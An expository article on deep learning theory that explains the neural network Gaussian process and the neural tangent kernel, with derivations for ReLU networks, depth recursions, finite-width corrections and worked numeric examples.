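# The neural tangent kernel and the neural network Gaussian process: how they differ and what each lets a wide network learn

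## Kernels, Gaussian processes and very wide networks

The neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) and the neural tangent kernel (NTK) are two mathematical descriptions of neural networks with very many neurons per layer. Each replaces the network with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The NNGP kernel describes the random functions that a network computes before training. The NTK describes how gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the network's output. Both descriptions become exact at infinite width, the limit in which the number of neurons per layer grows while the training set stays fixed.

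The infinite-width limit is attractive because it gives a formula for a trained network's predictions, which can be computed by linear algebra on a table of kernel values. For networks of ordinary size, no closed-form formula is known outside a few special cases. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the NNGP kernel as fixing a probability distribution over functions, and the NTK as governing learning by gradient descent as long as the network's internal representations barely change.

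### Networks and how they train

A feedforward network passes an input vector x through a sequence of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a fixed nonlinear function φ, the activation function, to the results. With one hidden layer of n neurons and a single output, this amounts to

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ φ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) + c,  with j running from 1 to n.

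The weights are aⱼ and wⱼ, the biases are bⱼ and c, and θ stands for all of them together. The width is n. A deep network repeats the hidden step, using the activations of one layer as the inputs of the next. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, φ(u) = max(0, u), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

At initialisation, every weight and bias is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Given m training inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the squared loss is L(θ) = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². Gradient descent lowers it by repeating the update θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the learning rate. If η is very small, the steps approximate a smooth curve called the gradient flow, which is the easiest version to analyse.

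Neural networks are hard to reason about in terms of their weights. The squared loss is convex as a function of the outputs f(xᵢ) but highly non-convex as a function of the weights θ. Many settings of the weights also give the same function. Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*, point out that renumbering the neurons of a hidden layer changes θ but not f. Neal (1994), in *Priors for Infinite Networks*, made a related point about Bayesian statistics, that a probability distribution over weights has no direct meaning and matters only through the distribution over functions it implies. Kernels make it possible to work with the functions directly.

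### Kernel regression

A kernel is a symmetric function k(x, x′) for which Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≥ 0 for any finite set of inputs and any real coefficients cᵢ. This condition, called positive semidefiniteness, guarantees that k can be written as an inner product between some set of features of x and the same features of x′. A familiar example is the squared-exponential kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/γ²), which equals 1 when the two inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth γ sets how quickly it falls.

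Kernel regression predicts the label of a new input x by the formula

f̂(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + εI)⁻¹y.

Here y is the vector of training labels, k(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and each training input, K is the m × m matrix of kernel values among the training inputs, I is the identity matrix and ε ≥ 0 is a regularisation constant. The product (K + εI)⁻¹y gives one coefficient αᵢ per training example, and the prediction is the weighted sum Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ). The inverse keeps two nearly identical training inputs, which carry nearly the same information, from being counted twice. With ε = 0 the predictor fits every training label exactly, provided K is invertible. A larger ε pulls the predictions towards zero.

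With one training input x₁ labeled 2, a kernel with k(x₁, x₁) = 1, and ε = 0.25, the prediction at x₁ is 2/1.25 = 1.6. The prediction is 0.8 at an input whose similarity to x₁ is 0.5, and 0 far away, where the similarity is 0. More examples require the same kind of arithmetic, but the matrix grows with the square of their number, so 50,000 training images give 2.5 billion entries.

### Gaussian processes

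A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A mean function and a kernel specify it completely. The mean is zero throughout what follows, and in a GP the kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between the function's values at x and x′. The kernel therefore determines what typical functions look like. A squared-exponential kernel produces very smooth functions, while the Laplace kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖/h) produces jagged ones.

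In Bayesian regression the GP serves as a prior, a statement of belief about the unknown function before the data arrive. Suppose each label is the function's value plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². Then the labels and the unknown value f(x) are jointly Gaussian: the labels have covariance matrix K + σ²I, and their covariances with f(x) form the vector k(x). The textbook rule for conditioning one Gaussian variable on others gives the posterior, the distribution of f(x) once the labels are known:

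mean: k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

variance: k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(x)

The posterior mean is the kernel regression predictor with ε equal to the noise variance σ². Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, trace this identity to Kimeldorf and Wahba (1970). Someone who believes in the prior will therefore compute the same predictions as someone who only wants a smooth curve through noisy points.

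GP regression gives a variance as well as a prediction, whereas kernel regression gives only a prediction. In the example above, with σ² = 0.25, the posterior variance is 0.2 at x₁, 0.8 at the input whose similarity to x₁ is 0.5, and 1 far away, where the data give no information. This variance is a statement about probability only if the unknown function is assumed to be a draw from the GP. Kanagawa and colleagues show that the formula also gives a worst-case bound that involves no probabilities. The square root of the sum of the posterior variance and σ² equals the largest error that kernel regression can make at a new input x, over all noisy targets of a fixed complexity. The posterior variance depends on where the training inputs lie but not on their labels, so even very surprising labels leave it unchanged.

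This distinction matters in practice for neural networks. A proof that a training procedure ends at a kernel regression predictor shows that the predictor equals the mean of a Bayesian posterior, but does not establish the posterior's variance.

### Eigenfunctions and the RKHS

Under mild conditions a kernel can be written as a sum, k(x, x′) = Σᵢ λᵢ ψᵢ(x) ψᵢ(x′). The functions ψᵢ are the kernel's eigenfunctions, which are uncorrelated with one another over the distribution of inputs, and the positive numbers λᵢ are its eigenvalues. For a standard family of kernels on periodic functions, the eigenfunctions are sines and cosines, and a wave that completes r cycles has eigenvalue r⁻²ˢ, where the whole number s sets the smoothness. With s = 1, a wave of ten cycles has a hundredth of the eigenvalue of a wave of one cycle. Kernel regression needs fewer examples to learn the components of the target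 that have larger eigenvalues. Gradient descent with a fixed kernel also learns these components first, a tendency usually called spectral bias (*The Physics of Data and Tasks*, 2025). The eigenfunctions depend on the distribution of inputs as well as on the kernel, so the functions that are easiest to learn with a given kernel can change with the data.

The reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of a kernel is the set of functions with finite complexity, as measured by the squared norm. If f = Σᵢ cᵢψᵢ, its squared norm is ‖f‖² = Σᵢ cᵢ²/λᵢ, so a component along an eigenfunction with a small eigenvalue adds a lot to the complexity. In the periodic example with s = 1, the wave of ten cycles has a squared norm a hundred times that of the wave of one cycle at the same amplitude. Kernel regression with ε > 0 finds the function that minimises Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + ε‖f‖², a compromise between fitting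 the labels and keeping the complexity low. A random draw from a GP has coefficients cᵢ = √λᵢ Zᵢ, with each Zᵢ an independent standard Gaussian number, so its squared norm is Σᵢ Zᵢ², which is infinite whenever there are infinitely many eigenfunctions. Draws from the prior therefore lie outside the RKHS, although the posterior mean lies inside it. Kanagawa and colleagues argue that these two facts are consistent, since under suitable conditions the draws lie in a slightly larger space of the same type.

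### Scaling the weights with the width

None of this touches neural networks until their outputs settle down as the width grows, and that depends on how the weights scale. Consider the one-hidden-layer network again, without biases, and write it as

f(x) = (1/√n) Σⱼ aⱼ φ(wⱼ·x),

with every aⱼ and every entry of wⱼ drawn from a Gaussian of variance 1. A sum of n independent terms with mean zero typically has size √n, so the factor 1/√n keeps the output of order one at any width. This form is the NTK parametrisation. The more usual recipe leaves out the factor and draws each aⱼ with variance 1/n instead.

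The two recipes give exactly the same random functions at initialisation but differ once training starts. In the NTK parametrisation the derivative of f(x) with respect to aⱼ is φ(wⱼ·x)/√n, so the sum of the n squared derivatives is an average and stays finite as n grows. In the usual recipe the derivative is φ(wⱼ·x), and the same sum grows in proportion to n. To first order, one step of gradient descent changes the output by the learning rate times such a sum times the current error, so with the usual recipe a learning rate that works at one width is too large at a much greater one. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, trained with a learning rate of 1.0 in their parametrisation, and noted that a network with 100 neurons per layer in the usual recipe behaves similarly at a rate of 0.01, which is 1.0 divided by the width.

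When the output carries a factor of 1/√n, each output weight moves by order 1/√n during training. This movement vanishes as the network widens, but the n movements together shift the output by order one. If the factor is 1/n instead, and the learning rate grows to match, individual neurons move substantially even at infinite width.

### One network, two kernels

Neal's 1994 report showed that a network with one hidden layer and Gaussian output weights becomes a Gaussian process as the number of hidden neurons goes to infinity. In *Computing with infinite networks*, Williams worked out the kernel for two types of hidden neuron and remarked that "it may be easier to compute with infinite networks than finite ones". In *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017) derived the limit for deep networks by widening one layer after another, and introduced the name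 NNGP. In *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018) proved the limit for layers that widen together. In the same year, Jacot and colleagues introduced the NTK and showed that at infinite width it stays constant while the network trains.

An infinitely wide network has two kernels. The NNGP kernel K(x, x′), which some authors call the conjugate kernel, is the covariance of the outputs f(x) and f(x′) over random initialisations. The NTK, Θ(x, x′), is the inner product of the parameter gradients ∇f(x) and ∇f(x′). *Thompson Sampling in Function Spaces via Neural Operators* (2025) warns against confusing the two. The architecture, the activation function and the variances at initialisation determine both kernels, without using the labels. Θ is the sum of K, which is the last layer's contribution, and a term for the layers below.

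The two kernels give different predictions when used in the same regression formula. With K and the noise variance σ², the formula gives the exact Bayesian posterior mean for the infinite network. With Θ and ε = 0, it gives the function that gradient descent on the squared loss reaches, averaged over initialisations. For example, suppose the one-hidden-layer ReLU network of the previous formula has a single noise-free training example, an input of length 1 with label 1. At a perpendicular input of length 1, Bayesian inference predicts 1/π, about 0.32, while gradient descent with the same architecture, initialisation and data predicts 1/(2π), about 0.16, on average.

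Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, attribute the difference to the learning procedure, since the NNGP is the limit of the Bayesian posterior and the NTK comes from deterministic gradient flow. The two also differ in the spread of their predictions. Across random initialisations, an infinitely wide network is a Gaussian process both before and after training. According to *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026), however, the process after training cannot, as it stands, be interpreted as a Bayesian posterior.

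## The NNGP kernel: the distribution of an untrained network

The NNGP kernel is easiest to derive for a network with one hidden layer of n neurons and no biases,

f(x) = (1/√n) Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x),  with φ(u) = √2 ReLU(u),

in which every aᵢ and every entry of every wᵢ is an independent standard Gaussian number. Let all inputs have length 1, so that the only thing that matters about a pair of inputs is the cosine of the angle between them, ρ = x·x′. The factor √2 makes up for the half of the neurons that ReLU sets to zero, and it gives f(x) a variance of exactly 1.

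### One hidden layer

The covariance of f(x) and f(x′) follows from multiplying out the two sums. The product has n² terms of the form aᵢaⱼ φ(wᵢ·x) φ(wⱼ·x′)/n. The output weights are independent and have mean zero, so every term with i ≠ j averages to zero. In the n terms that remain, aᵢ² averages to 1, and all the neurons have the same distribution, so

K(x, x′) = E[φ(w·x) φ(w·x′)],

where w is a single random weight vector. This formula is exact at every width. Only the claim that the outputs are Gaussian needs the limit.

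That claim follows from the central limit theorem. The output f(x) is 1/√n times a sum of n independent terms with the same distribution, mean zero and finite variance, so it approaches a Gaussian as n grows. The multivariate version of the theorem gives the same result for the vector (f(x₁), …, f(xₖ)) at any finite set of inputs, so the limit is a Gaussian process. If the network has several outputs, they become independent in the limit even though they use the same hidden neurons, because they have zero covariance and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent.

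### The closed form for ReLU

The average over w looks high-dimensional, but it depends only on the two numbers w·x and w·x′, so only the projection of w onto the plane of x and x′ matters. Let θ = arccos ρ be the angle between the inputs, and let the projection have length r and make an angle α with x. Then w·x = r cos α and w·x′ = r cos(α − θ). The direction α is uniform on the circle and independent of r, and r² averages to 2. ReLU removes every direction in which either cosine is negative, which leaves the range from θ − π/2 to π/2. Therefore

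K = (2/π) ∫ cos α cos(α − θ) dα = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]/π,

or, in terms of the cosine,

K(ρ) = [√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)]/π.

This is the arc-cosine kernel, which Cho and Saul published in 2009. It equals 1 at ρ = 1, 0.609 at ρ = 0.5, 0.318 at ρ = 0 and 0 at ρ = −1. Since f(x) has variance 1 everywhere, these numbers are also correlations. If a random network has the value 1 at some input, its expected value at an input 60 degrees away is 0.609. The outputs at perpendicular inputs have a correlation of 0.318 because ReLU activations are never negative, and on average a quarter of the neurons are active for both inputs.

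The example network has one hidden layer and no biases, which limits the functions it can represent. Since ReLU(u) = |u|/2 + u/2, f must be the sum of an even function and a linear one at any width, and the kernel satisfies K(ρ) − K(−ρ) = ρ. Adding random biases or a second hidden layer removes the restriction. Holzmüller and Schölpple (2026), in *Beyond ReLU*, use this kind of decomposition to work out which functions a bias-free network with one hidden layer can represent.

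Most activation functions have no formula this simple, so Lee and colleagues computed the two-dimensional average numerically once, on a grid of variances and correlations, and then looked up the value for each pair of inputs in the resulting table. Building the kernel matrix this way usually took less time than solving the linear system that followed.

### More than one hidden layer

In a second hidden layer, neuron j receives zⱼ(x) = (1/√n) Σᵢ Wⱼᵢ φ(wᵢ·x), with standard Gaussian weights Wⱼᵢ. At finite width these neurons are not independent, because they all receive the same random first layer. The way around this is to hold the first layer fixed for a moment. Each zⱼ is then a weighted sum of Gaussian numbers with fixed coefficients, so the zⱼ are exactly Gaussian and independent of one another, and their covariance is

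Ĉ(x, x′) = (1/n) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ·x) φ(wᵢ·x′).

The first layer affects the second only through this matrix. Ĉ is an average over n independent neurons, so its random fluctuations have a variance proportional to 1/n, and in the limit it equals the one-layer kernel. The second layer's neurons are then independent draws from a Gaussian process, which is the situation that the first layer's neurons were in, and the argument can start again. The result is a recursion. For weight variance σ_w² and bias variance σ_b²,

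K_l(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(u) φ(v)],

where u and v are jointly Gaussian with variances K_{l−1}(x, x) and K_{l−1}(x′, x′) and covariance K_{l−1}(x, x′). The starting point K₀ is the covariance of the first layer's weighted sums, which is simply ρ in the example. The variance of the example stays at 1 in every layer, so going one layer deeper means applying the function K(ρ) once more. At ρ = 0.5 the first hidden layer gives 0.609, and the second gives K(0.609) = 0.684.

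Other architectures have similar recursions. Bahri and colleagues give the recursion for residual networks, in which each layer also receives a copy of the previous layer, scaled by a constant γ. This copy adds γ²K_{l−1} to the formula. For convolutional networks, the recursion tracks pairs of image positions as well as pairs of images.

Cho and Saul had found the same recursion for ReLU. They justified it by applying the kernel's feature map to its own output, to imitate a deep network. Matthews and colleagues point out that this justification is faulty, because the feature map takes a finite-dimensional vector and may return an infinite-dimensional one, which it cannot take as input.

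### When the limit holds

The central limit theorem needs many independent terms of finite variance, and with one hidden layer this is almost the only requirement. According to *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021), any independent parameter distribution with finite variance leads to a Gaussian process, so the weights do not have to be Gaussian.

Lee and colleagues widened the layers of a deep network one after another, which gives every layer exactly Gaussian inputs. In a real network all the layers are finite together, so each layer's inputs are only approximately Gaussian, and the speed at which one layer converges could affect the distribution in the next. The recursion does not settle that case by itself. Matthews and colleagues proved that the Gaussian limit still holds when the layers widen together, for any fixed number of layers and even if the layers grow at different rates.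 The terms in a deep layer's sum are dependent but exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution the same, so the proof adapts a 1958 central limit theorem for exchangeable variables. The activation function must be continuous and must satisfy |φ(u)| ≤ c₁ + c₂|u| for some constants c₁ and c₂. ReLU and the sigmoid satisfy this bound, but an exponential does not.

Several kinds of network break the conditions on purpose:

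- If the hidden activations have infinite variance, a correctly scaled network with one hidden layer converges to a different kind of random function, an alpha-stable process, which has heavy tails.
- If one layer stays narrow while the others widen, the matrix Ĉ of that layer remains random, and the output is a mixture of Gaussian processes with different kernels. Deep Gaussian processes, which feed one Gaussian process into another through narrow layers, are of this type.
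- If the weights are coupled, the terms of the sum are no longer independent.

Matthews and colleagues list these as ways to avoid Gaussian behaviour, which could be attractive because the Gaussian limit removes a network's ability to learn hidden features.

### How wide is wide enough

A finite network is also a mixture of Gaussian processes, because its output is Gaussian for a fixed Ĉ but Ĉ varies between initialisations. This makes very large and very small outputs somewhat more common than in a single Gaussian. In the one-hidden-layer example, the variance of f(x) for a fixed hidden layer is an average of n terms 2 ReLU(wᵢ·x)², each with mean 1 and variance 5. The fourth moment of the output is 3(1 + 5/n), compared with 3 for a Gaussian. The excess is 10% at a width of 50 and 0.5% at a width of 1,000.

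The deviation grows with depth. Bahri and colleagues calculate the fourth moment for deep linear networks, whose activation function is φ(u) = u. With l hidden layers of width n, it is (1 + 2/n)ˡ times the Gaussian value, or about 1 + 2l/n times when l is much smaller than n. The error therefore depends on the ratio of depth to width, so a width that is large enough for three layers may be too small for a hundred.

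Mathematicians have since bounded the distance between the whole distributions. They usually measure it with the quadratic Wasserstein distance, the smallest root-mean-square gap over all ways of pairing the two sets of random outputs. *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) compares the known results. For a fixed set of inputs and nearly all common activation functions, the distance is at most a constant divided by √n. Some results improve this to order 1/n when the kernel matrix is not degenerate, which agrees with the 5/n in the fourth moment.

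The constants, though, grow with the number of inputs m. For polynomial activation functions, Wiederhold and colleagues show that the bound is of order √(m/n) at worst, so it is informative only if the width grows at least as fast as the number of inputs. Much of this growth comes from adding up the errors over all the inputs. When they measure the error per input instead, they obtain a rate of 1/√n for the whole random function over any bounded, closed region of inputs, but only for one hidden layer and polynomial activation functions. For ReLU, the bound on the whole function in their comparison covers inputs on a sphere in d dimensions and has a rate of about n^(−1/(8d − 2)). With d = 10 that is n^(−1/78), which is too slow to be useful in practice. These are upper bounds, so actual convergence may be much faster. *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* (2026) extends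 this kind of analysis to tensor programs, which are sequences of matrix multiplications and elementwise nonlinear functions that include most standard architectures.

### What depth does to similarity

Repeating the recursion shows how depth changes the kernel. The table gives K in the example for four pairs of inputs.

| Cosine ρ between the inputs | 1 hidden layer | 2 hidden layers | 3 hidden layers | 10 hidden layers |
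|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.85 |

Each layer makes every pair of different inputs more similar. After ten layers, the outputs at two opposite inputs have almost the same correlation as the outputs at two perpendicular inputs. With more depth, all the kernel's entries would approach 1 and a random network would compute a nearly constant function.

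How fast this happens depends on the activation function and on the variances at initialisation. Bahri and colleagues analyse it through the number χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ′(u)²], where u has the variance that the layers settle at. χ₁ is the factor by which one layer multiplies a small difference between the correlation of two inputs and 1. For the tanh activation function there are two phases:

- When χ₁ < 1, the network is in the ordered phase. The biases, which all inputs share, dominate, and the correlation approaches 1 exponentially fast with depth.
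- When χ₁ > 1, it is in the chaotic phase. The random weights dominate, and even nearly identical inputs drift apart until their correlation reaches some fixed value below 1.

On the critical line between the phases, where χ₁ = 1, the correlation changes much more slowly with depth. The ReLU example lies exactly on this line, because squaring √2 gives a factor of 2 and the inactive half of the neurons gives a factor of 1/2. Expanding the arc-cosine formula near ρ = 1 shows that, for large l, the gap between K and 1 shrinks in proportion to 1/l² instead of exponentially.

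These phases affect how well the kernel predicts. Lee and colleagues found that Gaussian process regression with K was most accurate near the critical line, and that accuracy fell more steeply away from it as depth increased. The information about the data lies in the small differences between K and its infinite-depth limit. At large depth, these differences fall below the precision of the computer's arithmetic, and accuracy drops to the level of random guessing. The best depth in their experiments ranged from 1 layer for 50,000 images of handwritten digits to 50 layers for 1,000 colour photographs with tanh.

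Depth changes the values of the kernel much more than it changes the set of functions in its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). Holzmüller and Schölpple prove that for ReLU networks with random biases, or with at least two hidden layers, the RKHS contains the same functions at every depth.

### Exact Bayesian inference with K

For a finite network, the integrals in Bayesian inference over the weights have no closed form. At infinite width, the Gaussian process formulas give the posterior, with K as the kernel. In the example, a single noise-free label of 1 gives a prediction of 0.609 at an input 60 degrees away, with a posterior variance of 1 − 0.609² = 0.63.

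Inference is exact under specific assumptions. Every weight and bias has an independent Gaussian prior, with the weight variances scaled by the width. Inference covers all the layers together, not just the last one. The labels equal the network's output plus Gaussian noise of known variance, which suits regression but is awkward for classification. Lee and colleagues treated classes as numbers, with a target of 0.9 for the correct class and −0.1 for each of the others. Finally, the network is infinitely wide, and the training set is finite.

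The formula also provides the marginal likelihood, the probability of the labels under the prior:

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log det(K + σ²I) − (m/2) log 2π.

The first term measures how well the kernel fits the labels, and the second penalises kernels that spread their probability over too many functions. Since K depends on the depth and on the variances σ_w² and σ_b², we can choose these settings by maximising the formula, without holding out any data.

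### Why the hidden layers do not depend on the labels

Bayesian inference over all the layers might be expected to change all the layers. At infinite width it changes only the last one in a way that affects the predictions. Helias and colleagues explain why by keeping the matrix Ĉ on the training inputs as a random variable, and computing its posterior. For a network with one hidden layer this is proportional to

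exp(−½ yᵀ(Ĉ + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log det(Ĉ + σ²I) − n γ(Ĉ)).

The first two terms are the log marginal likelihood with Ĉ in place of K, and they grow with the number of training examples. The last term comes from the prior. The function γ does not depend on the width, is zero at Ĉ = K, and is positive elsewhere. Moving Ĉ away from K requires a coordinated change in many neurons, so the penalty for doing so is proportional to n. If n goes to infinity while the training set stays fixed, this penalty outweighs any evidence from the labels, and Ĉ stays at K.

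In the example, suppose there is one training input, with label 3 and noise variance 0.25. Under the prior, Ĉ at this input has mean 1 and variance 5/n. A label of 3 is more likely when Ĉ is slightly larger than 1, so conditioning on it raises the mean of Ĉ. To first order, the posterior mean exceeds the prior mean by the variance 5/n times the slope of the log marginal likelihood at Ĉ = 1, which is ½(9/1.25² − 1/1.25) = 2.48. The shift is therefore about 12.4/n, or 1.2% at a width of 1,000 and 0.012% at a width of 100,000.

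Learning takes place in the output weights. The posterior mean of aᵢ is (1/√n) Σⱼ αⱼ φ(wᵢ·xⱼ), where α = (K + σ²I)⁻¹y is the vector of regression coefficients. As with gradient descent, these tiny movements add up in the output because they all line up with the hidden activations. The prediction is the same as if the hidden layers stayed at their random initial values and Bayesian inference applied only to the output weights.

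MacKay remarked that Gaussian processes do not learn hidden features, and Matthews and colleagues note that their theorem extends this concern to deep networks, where learned hierarchies of features are widely thought to be essential. The argument that wide Bayesian networks do not learn features depends on the training set staying fixed as the width grows. If the number of examples grows in proportion to the width, the labels can have an effect comparable to the prior's, and the networks do learn features.

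### Checking the limit against finite networks

Matthews and colleagues tested the limit on untrained networks. They computed the outputs of 2,000 random ReLU networks on 10 random four-dimensional inputs and compared them with 2,000 draws from the corresponding Gaussian process. They measured the difference by the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between the averages of any test function of limited complexity under the two distributions. At every depth the discrepancy fell as the networks became wider, and at a given width it was larger for deeper networks. The fourth moment depends on depth and width in the same way.

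They then compared Bayesian predictions from finite networks, with three hidden layers of 50 neurons, to those from the exact Gaussian process formula. They sampled the networks' posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which is slow but accurate if run for long enough. The two sets of predictions agreed closely on five of the six datasets. On a problem with four data points, the posterior means differed by 0.064 on average. On a one-dimensional benchmark of 100 points, sampling the network's posterior took 44 hours on ten processor cores, while the Gaussian process took a few seconds.

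The exception was a dataset on the water resistance of yacht hulls, with 100 training examples and six input variables. There the predictions differed clearly, and the finite network assigned higher probability to the test data. Having more examples than neurons per layer does not explain the difference on its own, since two of the datasets with close agreement also had 100 examples. The yacht data also had more input variables than the other five datasets. All six datasets are tiny by modern standards because the sampling was too slow for larger ones, so the agreement on them is weak evidence about large datasets.

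Lee and colleagues used larger datasets but made a looser comparison. They trained fully connected networks of various widths with Adam, a variant of gradient descent, and compared their test accuracy with the Gaussian process's. With ReLU and 45,000 training photographs from CIFAR-10, the best Gaussian process reached 55.7% and the best network 53.1%. With 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, the figures were 98.75% and 98.64%. Across two activation functions and six training sets, the Gaussian process was more accurate in 11 of 12 comparisons. The networks' accuracy approached the Gaussian process's as width increased, and the posterior variance was a good guide to the size of the errors on test images.

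They took this as a hint that gradient descent might approximate Bayesian inference. But two methods can have similar accuracy and still make different predictions on individual inputs. Adam also trained every layer of these networks, whereas the Gaussian process prediction is equivalent to leaving the hidden layers at their initial values.

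## The neural tangent kernel: how gradient descent changes the output

Gradient descent usually trains the hidden layers along with the output weights, so a formula for its effect on the output must account for changes in every weight. The neural tangent kernel does this with one number for each pair of inputs. Its derivation uses only the chain rule and holds for any model whose output is a differentiable function of its parameters. Width affects whether the kernel stays the same during training.

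### From the chain rule to a kernel

Under gradient flow on the squared loss, the parameters move according to

dθ/dt = −Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ),

where ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient of the output at xᵢ with respect to all the parameters. The output at any input x changes at the rate ∇f(x)·dθ/dt, so

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ Θ̂(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ),  with Θ̂(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

Θ̂ is the empirical NTK. If f now stands for the vector of outputs on the training set, the equation becomes df/dt = −Θ̂(f − y). Each training example changes the output at x in proportion to its error and to the inner product of its gradient with the gradient at x. An example whose gradient is orthogonal to the gradient at x has no direct effect there. Θ̂ is an inner product of gradients, so it is symmetric and positive semidefinite. Its features are the derivatives of the output with respect to each parameter.

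Jacot and colleagues describe training as gradient descent on the function itself, in which the loss is convex. The loss changes at the rate −(f − y)ᵀΘ̂(f − y), which is never positive. If the smallest eigenvalue of Θ̂ on the training set stays above some positive number, the loss falls to zero exponentially fast.

The equation does not yet give a prediction, because Θ̂ depends on the random initial weights and changes during training. At infinite width, Θ̂ no longer depends on the initial weights and stays constant throughout training.

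### The kernel at initialisation

Take the example network again, with one hidden layer, φ(u) = √2 ReLU(u) and inputs of length 1 whose cosine is ρ. Its gradients are

∂f/∂aᵢ = φ(wᵢ·x)/√n  and  ∂f/∂wᵢ = aᵢ φ′(wᵢ·x) x/√n,

so the empirical NTK is

Θ̂(x, x′) = (1/n) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ·x) φ(wᵢ·x′) + ρ (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢ² φ′(wᵢ·x) φ′(wᵢ·x′).

Both sums are averages over n independent neurons, so they settle down to their expected values by the law of large numbers. The average over the output weights' gradients becomes K. The one over the hidden weights' gradients becomes ρK̇, where K̇ = E[φ′(w·x) φ′(w·x′)] is the kernel of activation derivatives. For this φ, K̇ is twice the probability that a random neuron is active at both inputs, which is (π − arccos ρ)/π. Therefore

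Θ(ρ) = K(ρ) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)/π.

This equals 2 at ρ = 1, 0.942 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.318 at ρ = 0. The hidden weights contribute nothing for perpendicular inputs, because the gradient of the output at x with respect to wᵢ is parallel to x. At ρ = −0.5 their contribution is −0.167 and Θ is −0.058, so a training step that raises the output at one example can slightly lower it at inputs in this direction.

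The variance of Θ̂(x, x) in this network is 12/n, where n is the width, so its standard deviation shrinks only as 1/√n. At a width of 1,000, the empirical NTK at a single input has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 0.11.

### The recursion for deeper networks

For a deeper network, the calculation separates the last layer's weights from all the earlier ones. The output is f(x) = (σ_w/√n) Σᵢ Wᵢ φ(zᵢ(x)) + σ_b b, where zᵢ is the input to neuron i of the last hidden layer. The gradients with respect to the last layer's weights and bias contribute σ_b² + (σ_w²/n) Σᵢ φ(zᵢ(x)) φ(zᵢ(x′)) to the tangent kernel, and this term converges to the NNGP kernel K_l.

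An earlier weight affects f only through the zᵢ, so its gradient is (σ_w/√n) Σᵢ Wᵢ φ′(zᵢ) ∇zᵢ. Each zᵢ is itself the output of a network with one layer fewer. By induction, the inner product of ∇zᵢ(x) and ∇zⱼ(x′) converges to Θ_{l−1} if i = j and to zero otherwise. Only the n terms with i = j survive, and their average gives

Θ_l = Θ_{l−1} K̇_l + K_l,  with K̇_l = σ_w² E[φ′(u) φ′(v)],

where u and v have the covariances from K_{l−1}, and the recursion starts at Θ₀ = K₀. The term K_l is what the last layer's weights contribute, and Θ_{l−1}K̇_l is what all the earlier weights contribute together. Jacot and colleagues proved this by widening the layers one after another.

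Unrolling the recursion gives a separate contribution for each layer. With two hidden layers, the example network has the following ones.

| Weights | Contribution at ρ = 1 | Contribution at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | 1 | 0.684 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 0.431 |
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0.236 |
| Total Θ | 3 | 1.351 |

At ρ = 1 the layers contribute equally because K̇ at identical inputs equals χ₁, and χ₁ = 1 on the critical line, where the example lies. In the ordered phase, χ₁ < 1, so a layer's contribution shrinks geometrically with its distance from the output, and the early layers of a deep network hardly affect how it learns. In the chaotic phase, χ₁ > 1, so the contribution grows geometrically with that distance.

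The same calculation works for other architectures. *Tensor Programs II* (2020) computes each weight matrix's contribution to the kernel by multiplying the similarity of the signals entering it by the similarity of the gradients coming back to it. For a convolutional layer, which applies the same weights at every position of an image, it sums these products over pairs of positions. *Tensor Programs IIb* (2021) extends the analysis from initialisation to training.

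### Why the kernel stays constant

Suppose the example network starts with output 0 at x₁, its only training example, whose label is 1. To first order, training moves the parameters along ∇f(x₁) until the output has risen by 1, a displacement of ∇f(x₁)/Θ̂(x₁, x₁). The length of this displacement is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 at any large width, whereas the length of the initial weight vector grows like √n. An individual output weight moves by φ(wᵢ·x₁)/(2√n), which is typically 0.005 at a width of 10,000, compared with a typical initial size of 1.

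These movements all change the output in the same direction, so they still add up to a total of 1, half from the output weights and half from the hidden weights.

The kernel, by contrast, changes by at most order 1/√n, because it is an average over n neurons and each term changes by that order. With ReLU, a term can change by more, since φ′ jumps when a neuron switches on or off. But a movement of order 1/√n can switch only the neurons whose weighted sum wᵢ·x is already that close to zero. These are a fraction of order 1/√n of all neurons, so the bound on the kernel's change still holds.

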